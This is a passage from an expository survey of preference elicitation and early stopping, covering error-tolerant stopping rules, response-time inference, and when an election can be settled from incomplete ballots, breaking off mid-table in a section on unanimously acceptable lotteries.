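A simulated decision maker has an exact utility function, answers every question according to it and never gets tired. Researchers can therefore count the questions and compare each recommendation with the true optimum. Nobody knows a real person's true utility function, so researchers have to use other evidence, such as a later choice or the person's opinion of the recommendation. The person may have changed their mind by then.

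Braziunas and Boutilier (2010), in *Assessing regret-based preference elicitation with the UTPREF recommendation system*, tested minimax regret with 40 people, using software that helped students find rental accommodation. They examined whether the software found optimal or nearly optimal homes. They also examined whether users understood and accepted the minimax regret criterion, which a simulation cannot show. Benabbou and colleagues cite the trial as a successful demonstration with real users.

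People may also judge the length of an interview differently from a researcher who counts questions. In three studies of how people use elicitation software, Pommeranz, Broekens and colleagues found that users did not want to make extra effort that seemed unnecessary, but did find it helpful to explore how their interests and preferences affected which outcomes were desirable. Some questions that aren't needed to prove that an act is optimal may therefore still help a person understand the recommendation.

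### Longer questionnaires can give less valid answers

The simulations assume that the fortieth answer is as reliable as the first. Li, Krefeld-Schwalb and colleagues (2022) tested this assumption in four studies in *The More You Ask, the Less You Get*. They argue that each additional answer makes the estimate of a person's preferences more precise but also gives the person practice at the task. With practice, people develop shortcuts that suit a series of similar questions but that they may not use in real decisions, so the estimate's predictions can get worse even as it becomes more precise.

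In one eye-tracking study, 70 people answered 20 questions, each a choice among four laptops that differed on six attributes. One participant, drawn at random, would receive a laptop they had chosen, which gave everyone a reason to answer carefully. On average, participants looked at 77 per cent of the information on the first question but only 61 per cent on the last, by which point they were concentrating on fewer attributes.

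After each question, the researchers estimated the person's preferences and used the estimates to predict a separate choice between six laptops. They measured accuracy by the probability that the estimates gave to the laptop the person chose. Accuracy peaked at 69 per cent after six questions among people who made this choice after all 20 questions, and at 56 per cent after three questions among those who made it beforehand. The change in where people looked accounted for part of the later decline in accuracy.

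Another study asked 1,308 people to choose between smaller amounts of money soon and larger amounts later. The researchers estimated how strongly people discounted delayed rewards in general and how much extra weight they gave to immediate ones. The estimates of general discounting predicted choices in a different task most accurately after nine questions, and the estimates of extra weight did so after seven.

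The evidence from outside the questionnaires is weaker. Estimates of general discounting stopped getting better at predicting behaviours such as smoking and flossing after six questions, and credit scores after seven, but they did not get significantly worse. Li and colleagues note that many other things affect these outcomes, and that the money questions adapted to each person's earlier answers, which made the later choices more evenly matched and harder. This adaptation could explain part of the decline, but not the decline in the laptop study, where everyone answered the same fixed series. Wall (2015) had reported a similar result for choices about money, with validity peaking after 8 of 20 questions.

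None of these studies tested a rule that stops at an optimal act, and accuracy may peak at a different point with other kinds of questions. Still, they weaken the case for using a fully elicited model as the standard for judging early stopping, because its later answers may reflect habits people picked up during the questionnaire. Early stopping reduces this risk but does not remove it, since a rule may still need many questions before it can stop. In simulated problems with five criteria, 20 options and uneven weights, FITradeoff settled only 41 per cent within six questions, the point at which accuracy peaked for the people who chose their test laptop last.

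## What happens when some answers are wrong?

The guarantee that early stopping finds an optimal act assumes that every answer is true. But people misread questions, press the wrong button and change their minds. A stopping rule that treats every answer as certain can then identify the wrong act as optimal.

### A false proof from one slip

In the example with eight consequences, the analyst stopped with X1 after four labelled answers. Suppose the decision maker gives the same answers but mixes up a3 and a1 at step 3, saying that a1 is better, again with label 3. Four times the lead of X2 over X1 in expected utility is now

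[(u1 − u3) − (u8 − u7)] + (u6 − u5) + (u4 − u2).

The square bracket is positive because label 3 is higher than label 2, and the other two terms are positive because of the rankings. The test therefore succeeds after the same four questions, but it selects X2. Some errors are harmless. If the decision maker had mixed up a6 and a5 instead, the test would still have selected X1.

The analyst cannot detect the mistake, because each consequence appears in only one of the four answers, so the answers cannot contradict one another. A contradiction can arise only from a question whose answer the earlier ones already imply. An efficient procedure avoids such questions because they add no information when the answers are true.

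Full elicitation includes many of these checks, so errors are easier to detect than when elicitation stops early. If a person has a strict ranking of eight consequences and reverses one of the 28 pairwise comparisons, the error contradicts other answers unless the two consequences are neighbours in the ranking, which is true of only seven pairs. But more questions also bring more errors. If each answer has a one in ten chance of being wrong, independently of the others, the chance of at least one error is 34 per cent in four answers and 95 per cent in 28.

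### Counting mistakes instead of excluding weights

Escamocher and colleagues keep the idea of stopping when one option is certain to be best, but do not let a single answer exclude any weights. Their method works as follows:

1. Draw a large random sample of weight vectors.
2. Ask the person to compare two options.
3. Add one mistake to the count of every vector under which the rejected option is better.
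4. Find the lowest count, and keep every vector whose count is within k of it. These are the k-plausible vectors.
5. If one option is best for all the k-plausible vectors, recommend it. Otherwise return to step 2 with two options that are each best for some of them.

A vector that drops out in step 4 can come back later, because the analyst keeps counting its mistakes.

The earlier options P, Q and R are worth 0.2 + 0.7w, 0.6 and 0.9 − 0.8w. If w is really 0.7, a person might first say by mistake that Q is better than P, then correctly say that Q is better than R. The exact rule would then stop with Q, with a calculated regret of zero but a true loss of 0.09.

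With k = 1, the analyst continues and asks about P and Q again. The person answers correctly this time and twice more. The table gives the number of mistakes that each range of weights implies.

| Range of w | Best option | After 2 answers | After 3 | After 4 | After 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.375 | R | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 0.375 to 0.571 | Q | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 0.571 to 1 | P | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

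After four answers, Q's range is still within one mistake of P's. After five it is not, so the analyst recommends P, having asked three extra questions because of one wrong answer.

### How quickly wrong weights fall behind

Compare the true weights with some wrong vector. Only the questions on which they imply different answers can separate them. Let K be the number of such questions and ρ the probability that the person answers a question wrongly. A correct answer adds a mistake to the wrong vector, and a wrong answer adds one to the true weights. If B of the K answers are wrong, the wrong vector's excess of mistakes is

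(K − B) − B = K − 2B.

B has a binomial distribution with mean Kρ, so the excess has mean K(1 − 2ρ) and standard deviation 2√(Kρ(1 − ρ)).

For K = 10 and ρ = 0.1, the excess has a mean of 8 and a standard deviation of about 1.9. With k = 2, the setting Escamocher and colleagues used in their tests, the wrong vector can remain plausible only if its excess is at most 2. This is more than three standard deviations below the mean and requires at least four wrong answers out of ten. The exact binomial probability is 1.3 per cent, much higher than the normal approximation gives. For K = 15, the probability falls to about 0.03 per cent.

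A larger k gives more protection but takes more questions. If only two options are left, the method amounts to repeating one question until one answer is k + 1 ahead of the other. With an error rate of 10 per cent and k = 0, the analyst asks once and is wrong 10 per cent of the time. With k = 2, the analyst asks 3.7 times on average and is wrong in about one case in 730.

### Tests with simulated errors

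Escamocher and colleagues tested the method on choices among 1,000 options, with 100 simulated users for each number of criteria and an error rate of 10 per cent. They compared it with minimax regret and with a Bayesian method by Viappiani and Boutilier. The table gives the average number of questions and how often each method recommended the best option.

| Criteria | Counting mistakes | Minimax regret | Bayesian |
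|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10.7 questions, 100% | 4.6 questions, 60% | 12.1 questions, 97% |
| 4 | 22.2 questions, 100% | 7.8 questions, 34% | 17.9 questions, 99% |
| 5 | 30.4 questions, 97% | 11.9 questions, 34% | 26.5 questions, 97% |
| 6 | 35.9 questions, 100% | 16.7 questions, 28% | 35.9 questions, 100% |

Minimax regret needed far fewer questions but usually recommended the wrong option. With three criteria, its accuracy is close to 62 per cent, the chance of getting 4.6 correct answers in a row. A nearly optimal recommendation counts as a failure in these figures, so they don't show how much utility users lost.

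The mistake-counting method took 0.04 seconds per question, compared with 2.6 to 5.5 seconds for the Bayesian method. A slower version, which looks for the question that splits the plausible vectors most evenly, reduced the average number of questions for six criteria from 35.9 to 28.4. In another test, with four criteria and k still at 2, the method always found the best option at error rates up to 15 per cent. Its accuracy fell to 94 per cent at an error rate of 20 per cent and to 88 per cent at 25 per cent.

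Escamocher and colleagues also prove that the chance of a wrong recommendation tends to zero as k increases, and that the questioning ends with probability 1 if the analyst never permanently drops any question. The proofs assume that the sample contains a vector that implies the same answers as the true weights, and that each answer is wrong with probability at most ρ, where ρ is below one half.

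This guarantee is of little use for k = 2. With 4,000 vectors and an error rate of 10 per cent, the upper limit in the proof is above 1, and it falls below 5 per cent only when k reaches 39. Treating each wrong vector's excess as a random walk gives a sharper limit. The chance that a particular wrong vector ever gets k + 1 mistakes ahead of the truth is at most (ρ/(1 − ρ))ᵏ⁺¹, or 1/9ᵏ⁺¹ here. For all 4,000 vectors together, k = 5 is enough to keep the risk below 1 per cent.

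Independence may be the assumption least likely to hold in practice. The method sometimes repeats a question, and someone who remembers their first answer may give it again. If a person has misunderstood the question and is wrong more than half the time, repeating it makes the analyst more confident in the wrong option.

### Stopping when expected regret is low

A Bayesian method gives each possible weight vector a probability and updates it after every answer. In *Bayesian preference elicitation for multiobjective combinatorial optimization*, Bourdache, Perny and Spanjaard (2020) use this approach for problems with too many options to list. They start with a broad normal distribution over the weights and assume that random noise affects how the person compares the options' utilities, so errors are more likely when the options are close in value.

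Their stopping rule replaces the worst case in minimax regret with an average. The expected regret of option X against option Y is the average of max(0, U(Y) − U(X)) over the current distribution, where U is utility. The analyst finds the option whose highest expected regret against any rival is smallest. If that regret is low enough, for instance below a set percentage of its initial value, the analyst recommends the option. Otherwise, the next question compares the option with the rival against which its expected regret is highest.

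In the example with P, Q and R, suppose that every w is equally likely at first and that the analyst assumes a fixed error rate of 10 per cent. After the two answers that led the exact rule to stop with Q, Q has a 69 per cent probability of being best and P has a 17 per cent probability. Q's expected regret is 0.025 against P and 0.022 against R. Both exceed a tolerance of 0.01, so with that tolerance the analyst would continue. If the analyst then repeated the first question and received a correct answer, P's probability of being best would rise to 64 per cent.

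The expected regret figure can be too low because it compares Q with only one rival at a time. P is better than Q for high values of w and R is better for low ones, so the expected loss from choosing Q is the sum of the two figures, 0.047. An analyst with a tolerance of 0.03 would stop even though the expected loss is higher.

Bourdache and colleagues tested their Bayesian method on 50 knapsack problems with 100 items and five criteria, stopping after at most 15 questions. Its recommendations had on average at least 98 per cent of the best possible value when 16 per cent of the answers were wrong, and at least 96 per cent when 24 per cent were wrong. At the higher error rate, a method that treated every answer as certain stopped sooner, but its recommendations never exceeded 94 per cent of the best value. The Bayesian method took about four seconds between questions. Its results were weaker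 on a second problem, allocating resources to 50 agents, at around 86 per cent in the worst case. The simulated errors followed the noise model that the method assumes, but real errors may not.

The two approaches are related. If the error rate is a constant 10 per cent and all vectors are equally likely at first, each extra mistake divides a vector's probability by nine. With k = 2, the analyst therefore ignores only vectors that are at most 1/729 as likely as the best-fitting one. Counting mistakes requires no prior distribution and little computation, but it gives an error between two nearly equal options the same weight as an error between very different ones. A Bayesian analyst can weight them differently, but must specify a prior and a noise model that may be wrong.

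### Are quick answers strong preferences?

In time elicitation, the analyst also uses how long each answer took, so an answer can mislead the analyst even when the ranking is correct. There is good evidence that stronger preferences produce faster decisions. *Time is Knowledge* (Benkert, Liu and Netzer, 2024) describes the laboratory evidence as vast and cites field evidence from journal editors and eBay sellers. According to *Rethinking fast and slow based on a critique of reaction-time reverse inference*, differences in the strength of preference also explain why some studies found generous choices faster than selfish ones and others found the opposite.

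However, a tendency across many decisions is much weaker than the exact correspondence that time elicitation assumes. In *Revealed strength of preference*, Konovalov and Krajbich (2019) analysed choices about risk, delayed rewards and sharing money. Average response times were longest when people were close to indifferent. They then estimated each person's preferences from the slowest tenth of that person's responses, without using the choices themselves. These estimates correlated with choice-based estimates at 0.44 to 0.71, which is useful for comparing people but far from exact.

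They also found that long response times occurred almost only near indifference, so a very slow answer is good evidence of a weak preference. Short response times occurred at every strength of preference, so a quick answer is poor evidence of a strong one. This is a problem for time elicitation, which adds a comparison to R2 whenever one time is shorter than another, even if both are short.

Other influences on response times can bias the comparisons:

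- **Practice.** *Influence of learning strategy on response time during complex value-based learning* reports that response times fell steadily as people continued a task. Preferences that the analyst asks about late in a session would therefore look too strong.
- **Circumstances.** In *Cognitive Noise and Altruistic Preferences* (2024), average times in a number comparison task were 1.36 seconds in the baseline group and 2.6 seconds in the treatment group.
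- **Forced delays.** *Biased sequential sampling underlies the effects of time pressure and delay* found that the link between speed and strength persisted under time pressure but weakened when people had to wait before answering, probably because many had already decided.

An analyst can reduce these biases by randomising the order of the questions and comparing times only within similar conditions. *ResponseRank* takes the second approach, ranking times only within groups such as answers from the same person. Repeating each question and averaging the times does not fully solve the problem of noise. *Time will tell* (2018) shows that when choices and times are both random, comparing mean or median times is not enough to infer a preference, and the analyst needs the whole distribution of times. Collecting that distribution would mean repeating questions, which would use up the questions saved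 by stopping early.

Response times may be more useful for finding doubtful answers. In one of Konovalov and Krajbich's experiments, people faced the same risky choices twice. The choices they later reversed had taken a median of 2.36 seconds the first time, compared with 1.4 seconds for those they repeated. An analyst who can repeat only a few questions should start with those answered most slowly.

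### When the model is wrong

Sincere, consistent answers can still lead to a false proof if the analyst misinterprets them, as can happen with standard gambles. Under expected utility theory, v = 0.8 for someone who is indifferent between a certain comfortable stroll and a gamble with an 80 per cent chance of a very comfortable stroll and a 20 per cent chance of a miserable one. But many people appear to distort probabilities. Cumulative prospect theory describes this with a weighting function, and a common version gives a stated chance of 80 per cent a weight of about 0.68. Someone with v = 0.68 would then be indifferent, and an analyst who assumed expected utility would record 0.8.

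If the chance of rain is 25 per cent, going without an umbrella has an expected utility of 0.75. The analyst calculates 0.8 for the sound umbrella and concludes that it is certainly best, but its true expected utility is 0.68. The calculated regret is therefore zero, although the true loss is 0.07. Hines (2011), in *A Study in Preference Elicitation under Uncertainty*, looked for such failures in 81 pairs of simple gambles. A false proof that one gamble was best was possible in all 36 pairs where neither gamble was guaranteed to be at least as good as the other. The sizes of the losses in the thesis are less reliable, because the calculation applies the weighting function to the utilities when it should apply the inverse.

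Whether this is an error depends on what the recommendation is meant to achieve. Hines treats expected utility as the right standard for decisions and prospect theory as a description of how people answer. But the walker gives a 75 per cent chance of dry weather a weight of only about 0.64, and so would also choose the umbrella if asked directly. Someone who regards those weights as part of their preferences would not consider the recommendation wrong.

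Hines developed an alternative way to ask about gambles that is compatible with both theories. Jansen and colleagues' ranking questions avoid the problem during elicitation because they involve no probabilities. But their choice functions still compare acts by expected utility, so a person who rejects that standard may reject the result.

A wrong model of the person's preferences can also exclude the best option before the first question. Suppose three options score (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.45, 0.45) on two criteria, and the person prefers the third because it does reasonably well on both. Under a weighted average, the third option is always worth 0.45, while the better of the other two is worth at least 0.5. An analyst who discards options that cannot be optimal would therefore never ask about the third. Allowing for wrong answers does not help, because no weights make that option best.

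The analyst can detect this by asking the person to compare the recommendation with a few discarded options. Another warning sign is that many answers conflict with even the best-fitting weights. With 30 answers and an error rate of 10 per cent, about three answers should conflict with the true weights. If ten conflict with the best-fitting weights, at least ten must conflict with the true weights, which would happen by chance in only about one case in 2,200. The person is probably making more errors than the analyst assumed, or their preferences do not fit the model.

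### Confirming the answers that decide the result

To check the additive assumption about response times, Jansen and colleagues ask the decision maker to confirm the constraints behind a result before accepting it. This adds only a few questions, and it can also check Assumption 1 and catch ordinary slips.

They identify the relevant constraints as those that hold with equality at the solution of the linear program. In the test for necessary optimality, this can include too many constraints, because the minimum of 0 occurs when all consequences have the same utility, and every elicited comparison then holds with equality. The dual values, which a linear programming solver reports along with the solution, are a better guide. They are the weights with which the elicited inequalities add up to a proof. In the original example with eight consequences, only two comparisons of exchanges have positive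 weight. If the analyst inferred them from response times, the analyst could replace that inference by asking directly whether moving from a7 to a8 is a bigger improvement than from a5 to a6, and whether moving from a1 to a3 is a bigger improvement than from a2 to a4. For the decision maker who mixed up a3 and a1, the false proof depends on a1 being better than a3, so the analyst would ask about that pair again and the person would probably notice the slip.

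Suppose each answer has an independent 10 per cent chance of being wrong. The four ranking questions then have a 34 per cent chance of producing at least one error. If the analyst asks all four again, the chance that the person makes the same error twice on at least one question is about 4 per cent. This takes eight questions in total, still far fewer than 28.

The analyst can also rerun the stopping test with each answer left out in turn. If the act is necessarily optimal every time, it is optimal even if any one answer is wrong. When the answers are consistent, this is the same requirement as Escamocher and colleagues' rule with k = 1, applied to all compatible weights instead of a sample. The four-answer proof would fail this test because it depends on every answer, so the analyst would have to ask more questions.

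Asking people to confirm an answer works best when the error was a slip. People who misunderstood a question may misunderstand it again, and others may stand by an answer just to appear consistent. The analyst should therefore change the form of the question the second time, for example by reversing the order of the consequences or describing them in more detail.

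## When can a group decision be settled before everyone has answered?

A group can also settle a decision before anyone knows all its members' preferences. Suppose 100 people elect a chairperson by naming one candidate each, and after 80 ballots the three candidates have 46, 25 and 9 votes. The leader has already won, because the 20 remaining votes cannot close a gap of 21. When voters rank the candidates instead, the analyst may know only part of a ballot, and the stopping test has to consider every way the rest could be filled in.

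### Completions of partial ballots

A partial ballot contains the comparisons a voter has made so far and any that follow from them by transitivity. A completion is a full ranking that agrees with the partial ballot. Choosing one completion for each voter gives a completion of the whole election, which plays the same role as a compatible utility function for a single decision maker.

Konczak and Lang, in *Voting procedures with incomplete preferences* (2005), introduced the matching notions of optimality. A possible winner wins in at least one completion, and a necessary winner wins in all of them, where winning includes tying for first place. As with possibly and necessarily optimal acts, true answers can only shrink the first set and enlarge the second. (The paper prints the second of these relations the wrong way round.)

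Konczak and Lang show that further answers cannot change the outcome exactly when the sets of possible and necessary winners are the same. If the voting rule breaks ties so that there is always one winner, this happens as soon as there is a necessary winner. If the rule allows ties, a group that is happy with any of the tied winners can still stop at the first necessary winner.

Knowing the possible winners is useful even while the vote is still open. Lang points out in *Collective Decision Making under Incomplete Knowledge* that, in a poll to find a meeting date, people have to keep free every date that could still win. They can release a date once it can no longer win.

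### One answer from the third voter

Suppose three friends are choosing a holiday at the beach, by a lake, in the mountains or in a city. They use the Borda count, which gives an option 3 points for each first place, 2 for each second, 1 for each third and none for last. Ana ranks the beach first and the lake second. Ben ranks the lake first and the beach second. Neither has compared the mountains with the city, and Cleo hasn't answered at all.

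The beach and the lake have 5 points each. The mountains have at most 2, so they would reach at most 5 even if Cleo ranked them first. Cleo would then give at least one point to the beach or the lake, which would finish with 6 or more. The same is true of the city, so only the beach and the lake can win. The analyst asks Cleo to compare these two, and she prefers the beach.

The table shows the smallest lead that the beach can have over each rival on each ballot.

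| Ballot | Lead over lake | Lead over mountains | Lead over city |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Ben | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| Cleo | 1 | −2 | −2 |
| Total | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The analyst knows 11 of the 18 pairwise comparisons on the three ballots, including only one of Cleo's six. The beach wins by at least one point in all 48 ways the ballots could still be completed.

This test finds the worst completion of each ballot separately and adds the results, which works because Borda points add up across ballots. Konczak and Lang proposed a simpler test that compares a candidate's lowest possible total with each rival's highest. The beach could finish with as few as 6 points and the lake with as many as 7, so the simpler test would not detect that the beach has won. Like interval dominance, it combines two extremes that cannot occur together, since Cleo ranks the beach above the lake.

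Their test for possible winners is wrong too. Before Cleo's answer, it would have wrongly counted the mountains as a possible winner, because their highest total of 5 equals the lowest totals of the beach and the lake. In *Determining Possible and Necessary Winners under Common Voting Rules Given Partial Orders*, Xia and Conitzer (2014) reported the mistake and proved that necessary winners are still easy to find under any rule that awards points by rank. Possible winners are hard to find under the Borda count, even if each ballot is missing at most four comparisons.

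### How hard is the stopping test?

A problem is "easy" here if some method solves it in time that grows polynomially with the size of the election. The hard cases of the stopping test are coNP-complete. In such problems a "no" is quick to verify, in this case by showing two completions with different winners, but no known method always finds the answer in polynomial time, and most computer scientists believe none exists. NP-complete problems are the counterpart in which a "yes" is quick to verify.

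*Vote Elicitation* (Conitzer and Sandholm, 2002) studied the test for an analyst who has complete ballots from some voters and nothing from the rest. Xia and Conitzer allowed any ballot to be partly filled in. The table combines their results with one by Toby Walsh on knockout votes. It covers the case where every vote counts equally and there is no limit on the number of candidates.

| Rule | Winner | Whole ballots missing | Single comparisons missing |
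|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | most first places | easy | easy |
| Veto | fewest last places | easy | easy |
| Borda | most points by rank | easy | easy |
| Maximin | most support in its worst pairwise contest | easy | easy |
| Copeland | best record in pairwise contests | easy | coNP-complete |
| Knockout | survivor of a bracket of pairwise contests | easy | coNP-complete |
| Single transferable vote | last candidate left after repeated elimination | coNP-complete | coNP-complete |

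When whole ballots are missing, most of these rules allow a simple test of whether the leader has already won. For each rival in turn, the analyst fills in every missing ballot with that rival first and the leader last. If no rival overtakes the leader, the leader has won.

This doesn't work for the single transferable vote, which eliminates the candidate with the fewest first places in each round and transfers those ballots to their next choice. A missing ballot can change who is eliminated early, which changes the later transfers. Conitzer and Sandholm prove that it is hard to tell whether a candidate is certain to win even when only one ballot is missing. Their proof builds on an earlier result that it is hard to tell whether one voter can make a particular candidate, c, win. They add a candidate, h, who has almost half of the first places and always reaches the last round, but loses there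 to c and to nobody else. Telling whether h is certain to win therefore requires telling whether the missing ballot could take c to the last round.

The proof requires many candidates. With five candidates, one missing ballot can be filled in only 120 ways, and a computer can try them all. But a problem that is "easy" in the technical sense can still take a long time to solve. With four candidates and ten missing ballots, there are about 93 million combinations to try.

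For Copeland's rule, the two kinds of missing information give different results. Suppose a ballot already ranks the leader above a rival. Ranking a third candidate above the leader would help that candidate beat the leader, and ranking the same candidate below the rival would help the rival beat that candidate. Both would help the rival, but no ranking does both, so the analyst has to decide which ballots should help in which contest. The Borda count involves similar conflicts, but the analyst can resolve them separately for each ballot.

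### Why single comparisons can be harder than whole ballots

*Complexity of Terminating Preference Elicitation* (Walsh, 2008) had listed Copeland's rule as easy in both cases, but Xia and Conitzer's proof contradicts this. Walsh's own theorem concerns knockout votes in which some votes carry more weight, as at a shareholder meeting. With four or more candidates, the test is easy if the analyst collects whole ballots one voter at a time, but coNP-complete if the analyst collects single comparisons.

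Suppose A meets B, the winner meets C, and the winner of that contest meets D. One way for C to win is for B to beat A, C to beat B, and C to beat D. A missing ballot could support all three results by ranking the candidates C, D, B, A. The same holds for any candidate's route to victory, because losers are eliminated and so the required results never form a cycle. The analyst can therefore work through the bracket, assuming that the missing ballots support every result the candidate needs.

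A ballot that already ranks A above C cannot support both B over A and C over B, since together these would put C above A. Walsh uses this conflict to build elections that encode number partitioning, the problem of dividing a list of whole numbers into two groups with the same sum. Number partitioning is NP-complete. For the numbers 3, 2 and 1, the election looks like this:

| Weight | Ballot |
|---|---|
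| 1 | C, D, B, A |
| 5 | C, D, A, B |
| 5 | D, B, C, A |
| 6 | D, B, A, C |
| 4 | A above C, rest unknown |
| 2 | A above C, rest unknown |

The ballots with weights 6, 4 and 2 represent the three numbers, each doubled. The total weight is 23, so a majority is 12. However the unknown comparisons turn out, D beats both A and B, and A beats C by 12 to 11. So D wins the election unless C reaches the final and beats D. C can reach the final only if B has already knocked out A.

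The top three ballots give B a weight of 6 against A, and give C a weight of 6 against B. B and C each need another 6 from the ballots that represent the numbers. Those ballots have a total weight of 12, and each can add to only one of the two totals. C can therefore reach the final only if the ballots split into two groups of equal weight, which requires the numbers to split into two groups with the same sum. Here they can be split into 3 and 2 + 1. If the two incomplete ballots rank A first, C second, B third and D last, C also beats D by 12 to 11. Both C and D can still win, so the questioning has to continue.

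If the numbers had been 3, 3 and 2, no equal split would exist and D would be certain to win. Any fast method for recognising when such an election is decided would therefore also solve number partitioning quickly.

Walsh concludes that an analyst may prefer to collect whole ballots because it is then easy to tell when to stop. That seems a weak reason to ask voters for more than the decision needs. The theorem depends on weights that can be very large. With moderate weights, the analyst can keep a table of the totals that the ballots could reach, and with equal weights and a fixed number of candidates, the test is easy. Walsh shows that with three candidates, four completions are enough even for weighted votes: one that favours A, one that favours B, and one for each of the two opponents that C might meet.

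Restrictions on preferences can also make it easier to test whether the winner is settled. Suppose the candidates have a known order from left to right, and each voter likes candidates less the further they are from the voter's favourite in either direction. If the total weight is odd, one candidate beats all others in pairwise contests and also wins any knockout. The analyst only has to check whether a majority has already ranked one candidate above each rival. Under the single transferable vote, the test remains hard for weighted votes even with this restriction and only three candidates.

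### Minimax regret in elections

An analyst also has to decide whom to ask. Conitzer and Sandholm prove that this can be hard even if the analyst knows in advance how everyone will vote. Finding the smallest set of ballots that decides the election is NP-complete for approval voting, Borda, Copeland and maximin. In their proof for approval voting, every voter approves the eventual winner, and some also approve three rivals. The winner's lead becomes safe within the allowed number of ballots only if no two chosen ballots approve the same rival, and finding such a set is a known hard problem. Plurality is the exception, because the analyst can start with the winner's supporters.

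In the worst case, rules such as Borda and Copeland need nearly all the preferences to determine a winner. Lu and Boutilier (2020), in *Preference elicitation and robust winner determination for single- and multi-winner social choice*, looked for a method that works well on typical elections. They use minimax regret, measured in points under the voting rule rather than utility. It reaches zero once some candidate is certain to win or tie for first place.

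Before Cleo answered, the beach and the lake each had a maximum regret of 3, because she might have ranked either one first and the other last. Lu and Boutilier adapt the current-solution strategy, which focuses on the recommended option and its strongest rival, to a group of voters. They look for the voter whose answer could most reduce the rival's possible lead. If a voter's ranking of the two is unknown, they consider asking for it. If it is known, they consider asking about other options that might rank between the two. In the holiday example, this method would have Cleo compare the beach with the lake, and her answer would reduce minimax regret from 3 to 0.

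If the group stops earlier, the recommended candidate may be certain not to win. Suppose five voters each give their two favourites one point apiece. One chooses A and B, and another chooses B and C. The other three have not finished answering, but none will choose B and each will choose A or C or both. B will finish with 2 points, and A and C will have at least 5 between them, so one of them will beat B. Minimax regret still recommends B, because B can finish at most 2 points behind the winner, while A and C could each finish 3 behind. Lu and Boutilier see no problem in this, since B is the safest choice on the available information. If the group insists on a candidate who could win, it can choose the one with the smallest maximum regret among those candidates.

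They tested the method with the Borda count on 5,000 people's rankings of ten kinds of sushi and on 3,662 ballots from Ireland's 2002 election in the Dublin North constituency, where there were 12 candidates. The table gives the average number of comparisons per voter until the winner was certain.

| Data | Lu and Boutilier's method | Random questions | Full ranking by an efficient sorting method |
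|---|---|---|---|
| Sushi | 11.8 | 20.6 | 25 |
| Dublin North | 18.6 | 31.2 | 33 |

The method needed 47 per cent of the comparisons required for a full ranking in the first case and 56 per cent in the second. Most of the saving came from the choice of questions, since stopping early after random questions saved much less. This test understates the value of stopping early, though, because random questions are also an inefficient way to produce a full ranking.

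A group that accepts some regret can stop much sooner. In the Dublin data, minimax regret fell to 18 per cent of its starting value after 5.8 comparisons per voter, while randomly chosen comparisons took 24. Stopping this early depends on some similarity between voters' preferences. In simulated elections where all rankings were equally likely, the same method needed nearly full rankings. The Dublin sample may also be unusual, because it includes only the 8 per cent of ballots that ranked all 12 candidates.

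Asking one voter at a time makes the others wait. Lu and Boutilier describe an alternative by Kalech and colleagues, in which all voters name their next favourite in each round until there is a necessary winner. With this method, voters in small elections had to rank 10 to 40 per cent fewer candidates.

### When a question reveals other people's answers

When a procedure chooses its questions based on earlier answers, it can reveal those answers to later voters. Conitzer and Sandholm show that a voter who knows how many people have already answered can sometimes infer enough from that number to benefit from answering insincerely.

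In their example, three people, here named Ines, Jon and Kim, use approval voting to choose between A, B and C. Each may approve any number of options, and a random draw breaks ties. Ines is equally likely to approve only A or only C. Jon is equally likely to approve only C or both B and C. Kim's utility is 1 for A, 1/4 for B and 0 for C. A sincere voter approves the options worth at least 1/2, so Kim should approve only A.

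If all three vote at the same time, Kim has no reason to vote insincerely. Approving B as well would make a difference only if Jon approves both B and C. In that case, the sincere ballot gives Kim an expected utility of 1/2, and adding B lowers it to 3/8.

Under the quickest procedure, Ines answers first. If she approves A, Kim answers next, and A wins if Kim is sincere. If Ines approves C, Jon answers next, and Kim's vote is needed only if he approves both B and C. So if Kim is third, she can work out that C has two approvals, B has one and A has none. C would win if she voted sincerely. Approving B as well would create a tie between B and C, which is worth 1/8 to her, so she has a reason to vote insincerely.

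Conitzer and Sandholm propose that, when a procedure collects whole ballots, a voter should learn nothing except that the analyst wants their ballot. Elicitation then creates no new opportunities for strategic voting, because each voter must choose one ballot without knowing what the others have said, as in an ordinary election. This is difficult to achieve because the timing of the request is a clue to what the others have said.

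With single comparisons, the content of a question can reveal another voter's answer, as when the analyst asks one voter about A only if another has approved A. Conitzer and Sandholm therefore require a "nondivulging" policy, in which the next question to a voter depends only on that voter's own earlier answers. Other voters' answers may affect whether the question is asked, but not its content. Voters can then plan all their answers in advance, and each plan amounts to one ordinary ballot.

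The restriction can make elicitation less efficient. Lu and Boutilier's comparison questions violate it, because the choice of candidates to compare depends on everyone's answers. Lu and Boutilier also tested a version that repeatedly asks voters for their next favourite. In this version, other voters' answers affect only whom the analyst asks, so the policy is nondivulging if voters learn nothing else. It needed an average of 3.4 answers per voter for the sushi data and 5.5 for Dublin North, although naming a favourite from a long list takes more thought than comparing two candidates.

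*Lie on the Fly* (Naamani-Dery, Obraztsova and colleagues, 2019) considers the opposite case, in which voters see after each answer which candidates can still win. A voter whose favourite can no longer win may then misreport a comparison to hurt the stronger of the remaining candidates. Opportunities to lie are limited, because a lie must be consistent with the voter's earlier answers and will restrict later ones. The simulated voters lie only if, given what they know, the lie might improve the result and cannot make it worse.

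To limit manipulation, Naamani-Dery and colleagues propose a "careful voting center", which avoids, where possible, questions that a strategic voter could exploit. In tests with the Borda count on four sets of real data, manipulation was rare and had little effect on the result even without this protection. The careful centre made it rarer but asked more questions. Lu and Boutilier, in *Robust Approximation and Incremental Elicitation in Voting Protocols* (2011), noted that a coalition of voters could also exploit what the process reveals, but left the problem to future work.

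None of these remedies removes the manipulation that is already possible when everyone submits a full ballot. One response is to choose a voting rule for which a successful manipulation is hard to compute. Walsh points out that this can conflict with early stopping, because when it is hard to tell when to stop collecting whole ballots, it is also hard for a coalition to manipulate the vote. Adding one knockout round before a plurality vote avoids the conflict, since it makes manipulation hard but leaves the stopping test for whole ballots easy.

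### A lottery that everyone accepts

Some groups need everyone's consent, not just a majority's. *Learning Unanimously Acceptable Lotteries via Queries*, published in April 2026, studies this case. Its motivating example is an AI system that all stakeholders must approve. The group may choose a lottery over the options, and each participant accepts a lottery if its expected utility reaches a personal minimum. The analyst knows neither the utilities nor the minimums, and can only propose a lottery to one participant at a time, who accepts or rejects it.

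Lotteries can make agreement possible when no single option would. The paper gives this example:

| Utility | Participant 1 | Participant 2 | Participant 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option 1 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
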